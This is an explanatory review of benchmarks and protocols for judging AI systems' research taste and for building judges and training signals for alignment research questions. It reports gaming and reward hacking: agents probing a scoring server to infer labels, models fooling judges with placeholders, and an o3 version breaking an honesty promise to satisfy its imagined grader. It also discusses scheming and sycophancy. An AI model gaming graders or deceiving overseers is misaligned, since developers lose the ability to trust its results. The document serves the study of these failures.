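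Four to six people independently rated each argument in a subset of 52, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Before the discussion, individual raters' scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they differed by 0.058 to 0.069, and only three large disagreements remained. GPT-5's scores differed by 0.169. The comparison favours the humans because each person's final scores are part of the average, but their remaining disagreement was clearly small.

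Most of the large initial disagreements between raters were about what a text meant or how much detail an argument needed. Opposite views on the conclusion mattered less. In one case, raters with opposite views still largely agreed on how strong the argument was.

### Why agreement was higher

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the current LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. LMCA's developers estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain noise. If that noise is random, the experts' average has a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72, compared with about 0.1 for a single researcher's score in the first stage of TASTE.

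Part of that difference comes from the material. LMCA mixes strong arguments with many hopeless ones, which raises its reliability. TASTE's proposals came from one model, and the filters had already removed many of the weaker ones. LMCA's raters also worked together on the project, whereas TASTE's developers recruited ten outside researchers.

The tasks also differ, because a rater can judge an argument mainly from the argument and the text it attacks, while a researcher judging a proposal has to predict how an experiment will turn out and decide how much the result would matter. Those were the two largest causes of disagreement in TASTE. Choosing a research question also requires a view of what would matter, so the reliability of such choices will probably be closer to TASTE's than to LMCA's.

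A model could also earn some of its LMCA score without understanding the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written arguments in the dataset are disproportionately weak and that long arguments written by the team are almost always strong. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best models, so those models influenced which mistakes were corrected. Because Cooper rated nearly everything, a high score mostly measures agreement with Cooper's judgement.

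### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA makes up 60% of a broader measure that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone. The last 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about agents that can predict one another or that face copies of themselves.

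On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100, plus or minus 2.1. The estimated ceiling is about 91, based on ceilings of 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Fable 5 had already answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, and the developers loosely expected LMCA scores to start levelling off about a year later.

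Opus 5 led the index but scored only 51% on TASTE's standard test. Judging arguments may be a different skill from judging proposals. But Opus 5 scored 62% on TASTE under the other wording, which suggests that some of the contrast comes from noise in TASTE.

Some people object to the purpose of these benchmarks. The developers of the index hope that better conceptual reasoning will help AI systems reduce the risks of AI. The forum user williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, replies that today's models are already somewhat misaligned and are safe largely because they reason poorly about such matters. On this view, training away that weakness would turn vague bad tendencies into scheming, in which an AI system deliberately hides its aims. Advocates of the training acknowledge that risk but expect the benefit to safety research to outweigh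 it. Nobody has measured either effect, so the disagreement resembles those in TASTE that came from different empirical expectations.

A reader of TASTE worried that AI companies would use the benchmark to improve research taste in general, including for making AI more powerful. The developers replied that the benchmark is too small to have much direct effect and that its method for collecting better ratings matters more. They also doubted that gains on one hard-to-verify task carry over easily to others, because if they did, models would already be much better at such tasks.

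### Scoring a new argument or a new question

The LMCA dataset can also be used to test how well a model writes arguments. If a position already has three rated arguments against it, one model can write a fourth, and a second model can score it after reading the rubric and the three rated arguments. Cooper and colleagues describe the resulting scores as fairly accurate. The rated arguments show the second model how an expert applied the scale to other arguments against the same position. The RQ-Bench judges had no such examples.

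Research questions could be scored in a similar way. Experts would rate several questions about a paper or problem, and a model given those ratings would score new ones. Centrality would carry over well, as the share of current thinking that depends on what the question puts in doubt. Strength has no direct equivalent, because a question can't refute anything until someone answers it. The closest measure is the chance that the answer will show the current view to be wrong.

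The method in the invented paper about a bonus for admitting mistakes depends entirely on models not making mistakes deliberately, so the question of whether they would has a centrality of 1. If experts see a 30% chance that they would, the question scores 1 × 0.30 = 0.30. The question about Portuguese tax problems might have a 60% chance of a disappointing answer, but its centrality is only 0.1, so it scores 0.06. This ranking seems right, and scoring the two parts separately shows whether experts disagree about a question's centrality or about the chance of a disappointing answer.

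The product leaves out whether a question is obvious, so experts would have to rate that separately. It also works best for questions that challenge an existing view. A question about a phenomenon that nobody has considered may not threaten any stated assumption, and the rated examples would be least useful for judging it. In TASTE, rated examples lowered Opus 5's accuracy and led models to copy researchers' favourite techniques. Before using a model to score new questions this way, developers would need to check how closely its scores match experts' ratings on questions whose ratings it hasn't seen.

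## Choosing the next step in a research session

Researchers choose a new project a few times a year but decide what to try next many times a day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of these smaller decisions. The test uses sessions from January to March 2026 in which the company's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Several Claude models read only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's.

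Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 72%. The 13-point rise is about two standard errors, so the newer model is probably better at this task. Anthropic also estimated a more realistic maximum than 100% by having a model read the whole session and write an ideal answer, because the judge may sometimes prefer the researcher's step even to an answer written with hindsight.

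### Why 64% doesn't mean that models beat researchers

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's step had left room for improvement, and warns that the test does not compare models and researchers on equal terms. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a good step 70% of the time, independently, and the judge picks at random when both choose badly. In the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model would win 70% of the time by choosing a good step and another 15% by chance, or 85% in total. Moments when a researcher chooses badly are probably hard for a model too, which would lower that figure. Still, a model could easily score above 50% without being as good as the researchers.

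Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20%. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of one and 20% of the other would win 42% overall. Nobody has measured how common each kind is, and many ordinary decisions presumably fall in between.

The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have favoured steps that a Claude model would take. The result on strong moves shows that it didn't always prefer Claude's answer. But the judge could see that those moves had worked, so a bias could still affect closer cases. Researchers could check for this by judging a sample of the steps without knowing who had proposed them. Anthropic assessed a later model, Mythos 5.1, as still well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

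### What hindsight can and can't show

A judge with hindsight already knows some of the results, whereas the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often disagreed about how an experiment would turn out. For example, a researcher might spend two hours checking the training data for a run that keeps crashing, then discover that the computer has run out of memory. If a model had suggested checking memory first, the judge would have good reason to prefer that suggestion.

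The record can't show how an untried step would have gone. If another model suggested moving the run to a different machine, the judge would have to guess whether that would have exposed the fault in ten minutes or revealed nothing. A judge will also tend to favour steps that lead to the explanation reached in the session, even if there was a better one.

Hindsight can also make a sensible choice look bad. Suppose corrupted data causes 80% of crashes, memory problems cause the other 20%, and both take equally long to check. Researchers should then check the data first. But a collection of detours would contain only the 20% of cases in which that check found nothing. A model that always checked memory first would be right in all of them, although its first check would be wasted in four out of five ordinary sessions.

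Researchers can find out how the untried steps would have gone by trying them all. Kanke (2026) did this in *rTaste* with six models and seven recent papers on language processing. Each model, working alone or as a team of copies, read a paper, proposed five cheap experiments and ranked them. It also predicted whether each result would pass a threshold it had set. Other models then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three model auditors assessed the results.

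The agents' first choices matched the auditors' most valued experiment more often than random picks would have. But Kanke found no evidence that choosing this way was better than running whichever experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' choices also showed no advantage over those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five descriptions. The experiments had to fit into 45 minutes on one GPU, so the study can't show whether agents rank larger experiments better.

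Completing an experiment doesn't settle how good a choice it was. In four cases, agents tested whether a model's own errors harm its later output more than random errors do. Three set their threshold at 5 percentage points and passed it, while the fourth set it at 8 and didn't. All three model reviewers still thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Someone also has to judge whether the result matters, and in this study language models did that.

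### Choosing steps towards a fixed goal

Choosing steps is easier when every experiment returns a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe an alignment project of this kind, which *When AI builds itself* also reports. It concerns weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels examples, and the researcher looks for a way to train a stronger model well with those imperfect labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

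(trained model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points in the gap, or 75%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task about people's preferences between chatbot answers. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

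The agents had far more working time and could submit unlimited predictions to the server that scored the test. Some abused this by changing one prediction at a time and using the change in score to work out the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, so it wasn't just exploiting the original test. But one of the leading methods brought no clear improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production system.

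People had chosen the problem, partly because it has a single objective measure of success, and designed the scoring. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance worked much worse than letting the agents develop ideas as results came in. Wen and Qiu's team explain that many ideas that sounded principled didn't work.

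Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas may make up for a lack of taste, but this depends on a reliable test of which ideas work. If one idea in 100 works, an agent that tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. But if the test wrongly passes 5% of the bad ideas, about 15 bad ideas will pass along with about three good ones. Anthropic therefore expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

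*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with experts on more equal terms. It used eight AI research tasks, each with a fixed problem and 40 hours of computing on one GPU. A model or a person decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them all. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best of at least two experts on each task.

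This is good evidence that a current model can choose experiments better than experts when the goal is clear and feedback is quick. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring rule, a setup closer to ordinary research. The multiplier of Opus 5, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they examined contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so these tasks may not have required invention.

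In a later study, Anthropic gave Claude agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training, according to Anthropic's full report, so the agents could learn from many failed attempts. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six safety researchers closed 20% on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method also did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents' methods were often similar, and on sycophancy 98% of them used the same published technique.

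### Choosing the problem

An agent in the weak-to-strong project could learn within hours whether reweighting the data had helped. But no score could measure whether training one small model with another resembles supervising superhuman AI closely enough for the answer to matter, so someone had to judge that before the project began. Similarly, Anthropic's agents could reduce sycophancy because benchmarks for it already existed. Anthropic notes that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and spotting one of those would be what the psychologists call problem finding.

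Skill at choosing steps may still be some evidence of skill at choosing problems, since both require predicting what an investigation will show. Anthropic argues that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. It also argues that AI progress consists mostly of incremental work, so people who only set directions could oversee far more research than before. Only the first argument requires models to choose problems well, and neither the detour test nor TasteVal measures whether they can.

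Kanke's study comes closer because the agents chose their own questions after reading a paper. About 66% of their experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all four of the larger models proposed the same check first, whether they worked alone or in a team. But two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote two thirds of the experiments that the model reviewers considered non-obvious and more than a check of the paper. Some current models therefore seem much better than others at proposing such experiments, at least as judged by other models.

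Zhong and colleagues found that model-written proposals match human papers far more often in their problems and motivations than in their approaches and plans. Planning may therefore be the weaker part of these proposals. However, the researchers had given the models a direction, and choosing a problem a field is already working on doesn't require noticing one the field has overlooked.

### Predicting what researchers did next

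Where no score exists, evaluators can compare a model's suggestions with what researchers did next. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, which Dani Roytburg and a co-author posted on LessWrong in July 2026, does this with four recent alignment papers. The pair showed seven models each paper's main finding but hid the follow-up experiments. The models proposed up to 64 experiments at a time, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which ones matched a hidden experiment. A proposal matched only if it varied the same thing in the same way.

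The results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments in one paper, 10 of 12 in another and 7 of 9 in a third, but only 2 of 7 in the fourth. That paper showed that a model trained on a mixture of good and harmful examples can behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembles the harmful ones. The five experiments that every model missed in that paper involved inoculation prompting, in which developers add to the training examples an instruction to behave badly, so that the model is less likely to do so without the instruction. Even after the researchers revealed one of these experiments, two of the others never appeared in 35 further attempts.

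When a model fails to predict the authors' next experiment, that experiment may be insightful, or it may be one of many reasonable choices. One model suggested giving investigators the misbehaving model without its training data, to see whether they could discover what triggered the behaviour. The experiment was sensible but earned no credit because the authors hadn't run it. A test that rewards predicting the authors' experiments favours obvious ones, although it could help identify ideas too obvious to deserve credit.

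The post originally reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised one of the papers. A reader objected that Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, two months before the paper came out. Roytburg had only asked the models whether they recognised the paper, and these two had probably answered yes by mistake. He accepted the correction and ran a new check, and no model could name any of the paper's six authors. The reader doubted that any model had memorised any of the four papers, and was more concerned about the small number of papers and attempts.

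In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models a project's goal and results and asked which of two directions it should pursue next. The project's researchers had recommended one direction, and the other came from a similar paper. The models saw each of 80 pairs in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the researchers' direction both times for 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. In a small trial with ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, 61% of choices matched the researchers'.

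The other direction may be better than the one the authors chose, so their choice can't be treated as the correct answer. One pair concerned a system that, like Si and colleagues', trains a model on the results of its own ideas. The authors wanted to improve the program that carries out the ideas so that it could handle more complex ones. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to change the training objective so that training would improve the best ideas and not just the average. Both are reasonable responses to the same evidence. Matching the authors also doesn't require judging which direction is worth pursuing. A rule that always picked the direction whose text was more similar to the project description would match them in 80% of pairs, more often than any of the models did.

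## Building a test and a training signal for alignment questions

Some alignment questions are no harder to score than questions in other fields. A team that asks whether a change in training makes a current model less sycophantic can run the experiment within days and see whether the answer was useful. But no team can yet check whether a method that keeps current models honest would still work on a system capable enough to recognise every test, because that system doesn't exist. Once it does, the answer may come too late to help. Few people have enough experience to judge such questions, and those who do often disagree, as the TASTE ratings showed.

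### Why mistakes are hard to catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research contains many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding which research directions are worth pursuing.

They argue that nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or models deliberately trained to misbehave, and have to judge how far the results carry over. In most sciences, later experiments expose bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, if researchers wrongly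 conclude that a system is safe, developers could deploy it before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) similarly suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes provide safe feedback.

This argument applies less strongly to questions than to safety assessments, because a bad question usually wastes a few months of work. But Bowkis and colleagues also warn about studies that share an assumption, which matters for choosing questions. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing that a system is dangerous. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. But if all ten would miss it whenever a shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. A question that tests the assumption is then far more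 useful than an eleventh study of the same kind, but a judge who reads one question at a time can't see this.

Joe Carlsmith (2025) was more hopeful about part of the field in his earlier *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He thinks much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. That seems right for the sycophancy question, and it suggests building the first test from similar questions. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing models on research projects that finished after the models' training data ended, since the results are available but the models haven't seen them.

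### How many comparisons a test needs

If a judge's accuracy is near 50% and the test has *n* independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). With TASTE's 92 pairs, that is 10 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes (0.98/0.025)², or about 1,540 pairs.

TASTE's margin of error is wider than it would be if its 92 pairs were independent, because the pairs reuse 50 proposals. If they gave only as much information as 46 independent pairs, the margin would be 14 points.

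If each question appears in only one pair, 1,540 pairs would need 3,080 questions. With four raters per question and ten minutes per rating, as in TASTE, the ratings would take about 2,050 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Research questions are shorter than proposals and should take less time to read, but discarding the pairs that raters are unsure about would mean rating more questions.

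Comparing two models on the same pairs takes fewer pairs than testing them on different ones, because only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose training raises accuracy from 60% to 65%, and the two models differ in this way on 30% of the pairs. A test would then need about 940 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A developer who compares several training methods on 92 pairs will mostly be choosing by luck.

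### What a judge's accuracy is worth

A judge's main use is to pick the best of several questions, and its pairwise accuracy can be converted into an estimate of how much that helps. Suppose the judge's scores and the questions' quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. For a randomly chosen pair, the chance that the judge prefers the better question is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

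An accuracy of 60%, the best any model achieved on TASTE, implies a correlation of 0.31. The researchers' estimated 77% implies 0.75.

The best of ten random questions is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and choosing with a judge achieves a fraction *r* of that gain. A judge with 60% accuracy would therefore pick questions that average 0.48 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 68th percentile. A judge with 77% accuracy would pick questions that average 1.15 standard deviations above it, or about the 88th percentile. The weaker judge would have to choose from roughly 6,000 questions to do as well as the stronger one does with ten.

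These estimates are too high for TASTE because its filters kept only pairs with wide score gaps, and such pairs are easier to judge. The last two columns of the table show what the same accuracies would imply if every pair differed by two standard deviations in quality.

| Accuracy | Correlation, random pairs | Gain from best of ten | Correlation, wide gaps | Gain from best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
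| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

"Quality" here means whatever the experts' labels measure. If the labels correlate at 0.5 with a question's eventual value, and the judge's scores contain no information about value beyond what the labels capture, the gains in eventual value are half those in the table.

The ten candidates must also resemble the questions in the test. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) illustrates why, using 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from some prompts having better answers than others. Selecting answers by GPT-5's scores achieved 21% of the gain from perfect selection, less than the 27% that the normal model predicts.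 About two thirds of GPT-5's comparisons were ties.

Most of TASTE's pairs compare proposals written for different questions, so accuracy on them may similarly overstate how well a model would choose among questions on one topic. Asking for direct comparisons helps with ties. In a simpler test with two answers per prompt, Landesberg's judge captured 61% of the possible gain with direct comparisons, up from 21% without them, although some deliberately easy pairs inflated those figures.

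### Training against the judge

In the normal model, choosing among more questions always helps, even if only slightly, but training can eventually make results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human opinion, trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Random, normally distributed errors can't produce this decline, so the smaller models must have had mistakes that the language model could exploit.

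Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That figure comes from GPT-3-generation models and isn't a fixed threshold, since IntelliAsk's reward model learned something from 572 rated questions. But it suggests that 92 pairs are too few to train a judge, though enough to test one.

More comparisons help surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the expected gain in true quality is at most

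*σ*√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *σ* is the standard deviation of quality, *M* is the number of comparisons, *p* is the share of the compared items that are relevant to the task at hand, and *K* measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. Their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this pattern closely. If optimisation isn't the limit, going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

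The formula also gives a rough guide to how hard to optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend keeping *K* near ln(*pM*). With 1,540 comparisons, 1% of them on a given alignment topic, ln(*pM*) is about 2.7. Picking the best of ten questions gives a *K* of 1.4 and picking the best of 100 gives 3.6, so even choosing among 100 could be too much optimisation.

Over-optimising for a language-model judge's approval can raise approval without making answers more accurate. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and learned from the verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at about 20%. Three models from different companies, judging as a panel, still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the model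 from reasoning at length, and the gap between approval and accuracy was much smaller when it could. Zhou largely fixed the problem by making the judge commit to its own answer first, but a judge of research questions can't do this because an open question has no answer to commit to.

A better judge reduces the damage from judge hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) paired two small models with judges in 12 combinations. The judge's approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Larger judges were harder to fool than smaller ones from the same family. Among the controls, only the larger model trained on correct answers clearly improved, by 5.4 points.

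Breaking the judgement into rubric criteria doesn't remove the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using detailed lists of criteria. When a weak judge graded answers to the medical questions, the share of newly awarded credits that three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. Similarly, training on a rubric that rewards research questions for naming a gap, a method and a safety benefit could produce questions that name all three but aren't worth asking.

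In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas. Their judge compared each idea with the abstract of a published paper and rewarded a match. The model learned to write a placeholder instead of an idea, and the judge filled in the missing idea itself and counted it as a match. After trying more than 50 prompts, the team settled on a panel of models that debated each idea. On 177 examples labelled by experts, every idea the panel approved was a real match.

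That result is less reassuring because the team had used the same 177 examples to improve the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the small subset used to tune it but only 51.9% on the full set. A fixed set of examples also can't include tricks that a model hasn't discovered yet. Retraining the judge on fresh human ratings slows over-optimisation, but the benefit shrinks with each round, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

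### Models that aim at the grader

A model can learn to exploit a judge without knowing that the judge exists, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A reward-seeking model also forms beliefs about its grader and acts on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke it 87% of the time after further training on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents describing one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's beliefs about its grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

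Adding more varied training examples may not remove reward-seeking. A model that optimizes for useful questions and one that optimizes for the judge's approval will produce the same questions wherever the judge is right, so training rewards both equally. Their questions differ where the judge is wrong or absent, and on alignment questions nobody knows which cases those are. A reward-seeking model might also avoid questions that its judges tend to score low, even if they concern its own behaviour.

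Developers could adapt the test to research questions. They would train one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader prefers questions about interpretability while the developers want questions about monitoring. They would train another copy on the same documents with the two topics swapped. If each copy proposes the kind of question it was told the grader prefers, the model is optimizing for the grader's approval rather than for what the developers want.

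### Blind spots and filters

Even a judge that nobody exploits will inherit the faults of the experts it imitates. A judge trained on the scores from Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, for example, would probably learn to penalise highly novel proposals. Experts can also share an assumption that none of them questions. Before 2008, analysts priced packages of mortgage debt using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. The most useful question would have been what would happen if prices fell everywhere at once, but analysts who thought that impossible might have rated it poorly.

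A judge that can't recognise brilliant questions could still be useful, because removing bad ones saves researchers time. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), a pre-registered study, supports this for hypotheses about the design and tuning of neural networks, where benchmarks record the correct answers. The benefit for alignment questions would be smaller with current judges. Under the normal model, if a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.31 with quality, dropping the worst-scoring quarter of questions raises average quality by 0.13 standard deviations.

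A filter can also raise the average quality of questions while removing most of the best ones. Suppose a model writes 200 questions, of which 60 are flawed, 130 are sound but ordinary, and 10 are unusual and important. A judge rejects 70% of the flawed questions, 10% of the ordinary ones and 60% of the unusual ones. The flawed share falls from 30% to 13%, but six of the ten important questions are lost.

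The filter is safer if it rejects questions only for faults that someone can check, such as a false presupposition. Researchers should also read a random sample of the rejected questions. In this example, 6 of the 61 rejected questions are important, so a sample of 20 would include at least one important question about 90% of the time, but the reader would still have to recognise it.

### A protocol for testing and training

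The following design is an inference from these results and from the earlier experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

Before starting work, researchers would write down the questions they are considering, and the test would include any they later abandon. This avoids RQ-Bench's problem with hindsight. Models would write one question for each human question, using the same background material, and would be allowed to use outside ideas. An editor would rewrite all the questions in the same style and at the same length. Raters would guess whether a human or a model wrote each question, and if they did better than chance, the blinding would have failed.

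Four researchers who work on the topic would then follow TASTE's procedure, rating each question individually before discussing it in two separate pairs. Raters would record their confidence, but the organisers would report results for all questions as well as for the confident ratings, so that difficult choices still counted.

Each part of insightfulness would get its own score:

| Part | How to score it |
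|---|---|
| Not obvious | Give the same background to 20 other researchers and count how many write the same question |
| Can be pursued | Estimate the chance that two people could get an informative result in four months |
| Would change understanding | Estimate how far each possible answer would move a forecast or change a research plan |
| Sound presuppositions | List what the question takes for granted and look for evidence against each item |

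A question that clearly failed on one part would be excluded, however well it did on the others. The novelty ratings in TASTE suggest that a judge trained on separate scores might also do better than one trained on overall verdicts.

Developers would first use the judge only to choose among a handful of questions, then move to reinforcement learning if that worked. During training, they would need a measure that never affects the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one version, in which a stronger model grades the outputs every 20 steps. A constant bias in the judge wouldn't make the training score rise while the stronger model's score falls, so that pattern is a warning sign. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that model judges agree more with one another than with people when they grade on a scale, so a second model may miss the same faults. A separate group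 of researchers should therefore compare questions from before and after training, without the rubric. With 200 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. The developers would stop training if the group's preference for the new questions stopped growing while the reward kept rising.

The organisers would also have to test whether highly rated questions lead to useful results. They would pay people to pursue questions chosen at random from the whole range of scores, because following up only the highest-rated ones would miss good questions that the judge had wrongly rejected. Other researchers would then assess what the results had changed, without seeing the original ratings.

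This step takes the most work. At the Stanford study's average of 103 hours per idea, 100 questions would take about 10,000 hours, or five working years. With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.30 between ratings and results would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47. With 40 questions, the interval would include zero. AI agents could pursue some of the questions with less human time, but using them would bias the sample toward questions that a computer can answer quickly.

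Researchers can't follow up this way on questions about systems that don't exist yet. They can still record the questions now, along with ratings and the reasons for those ratings, and assess the questions when such systems appear.
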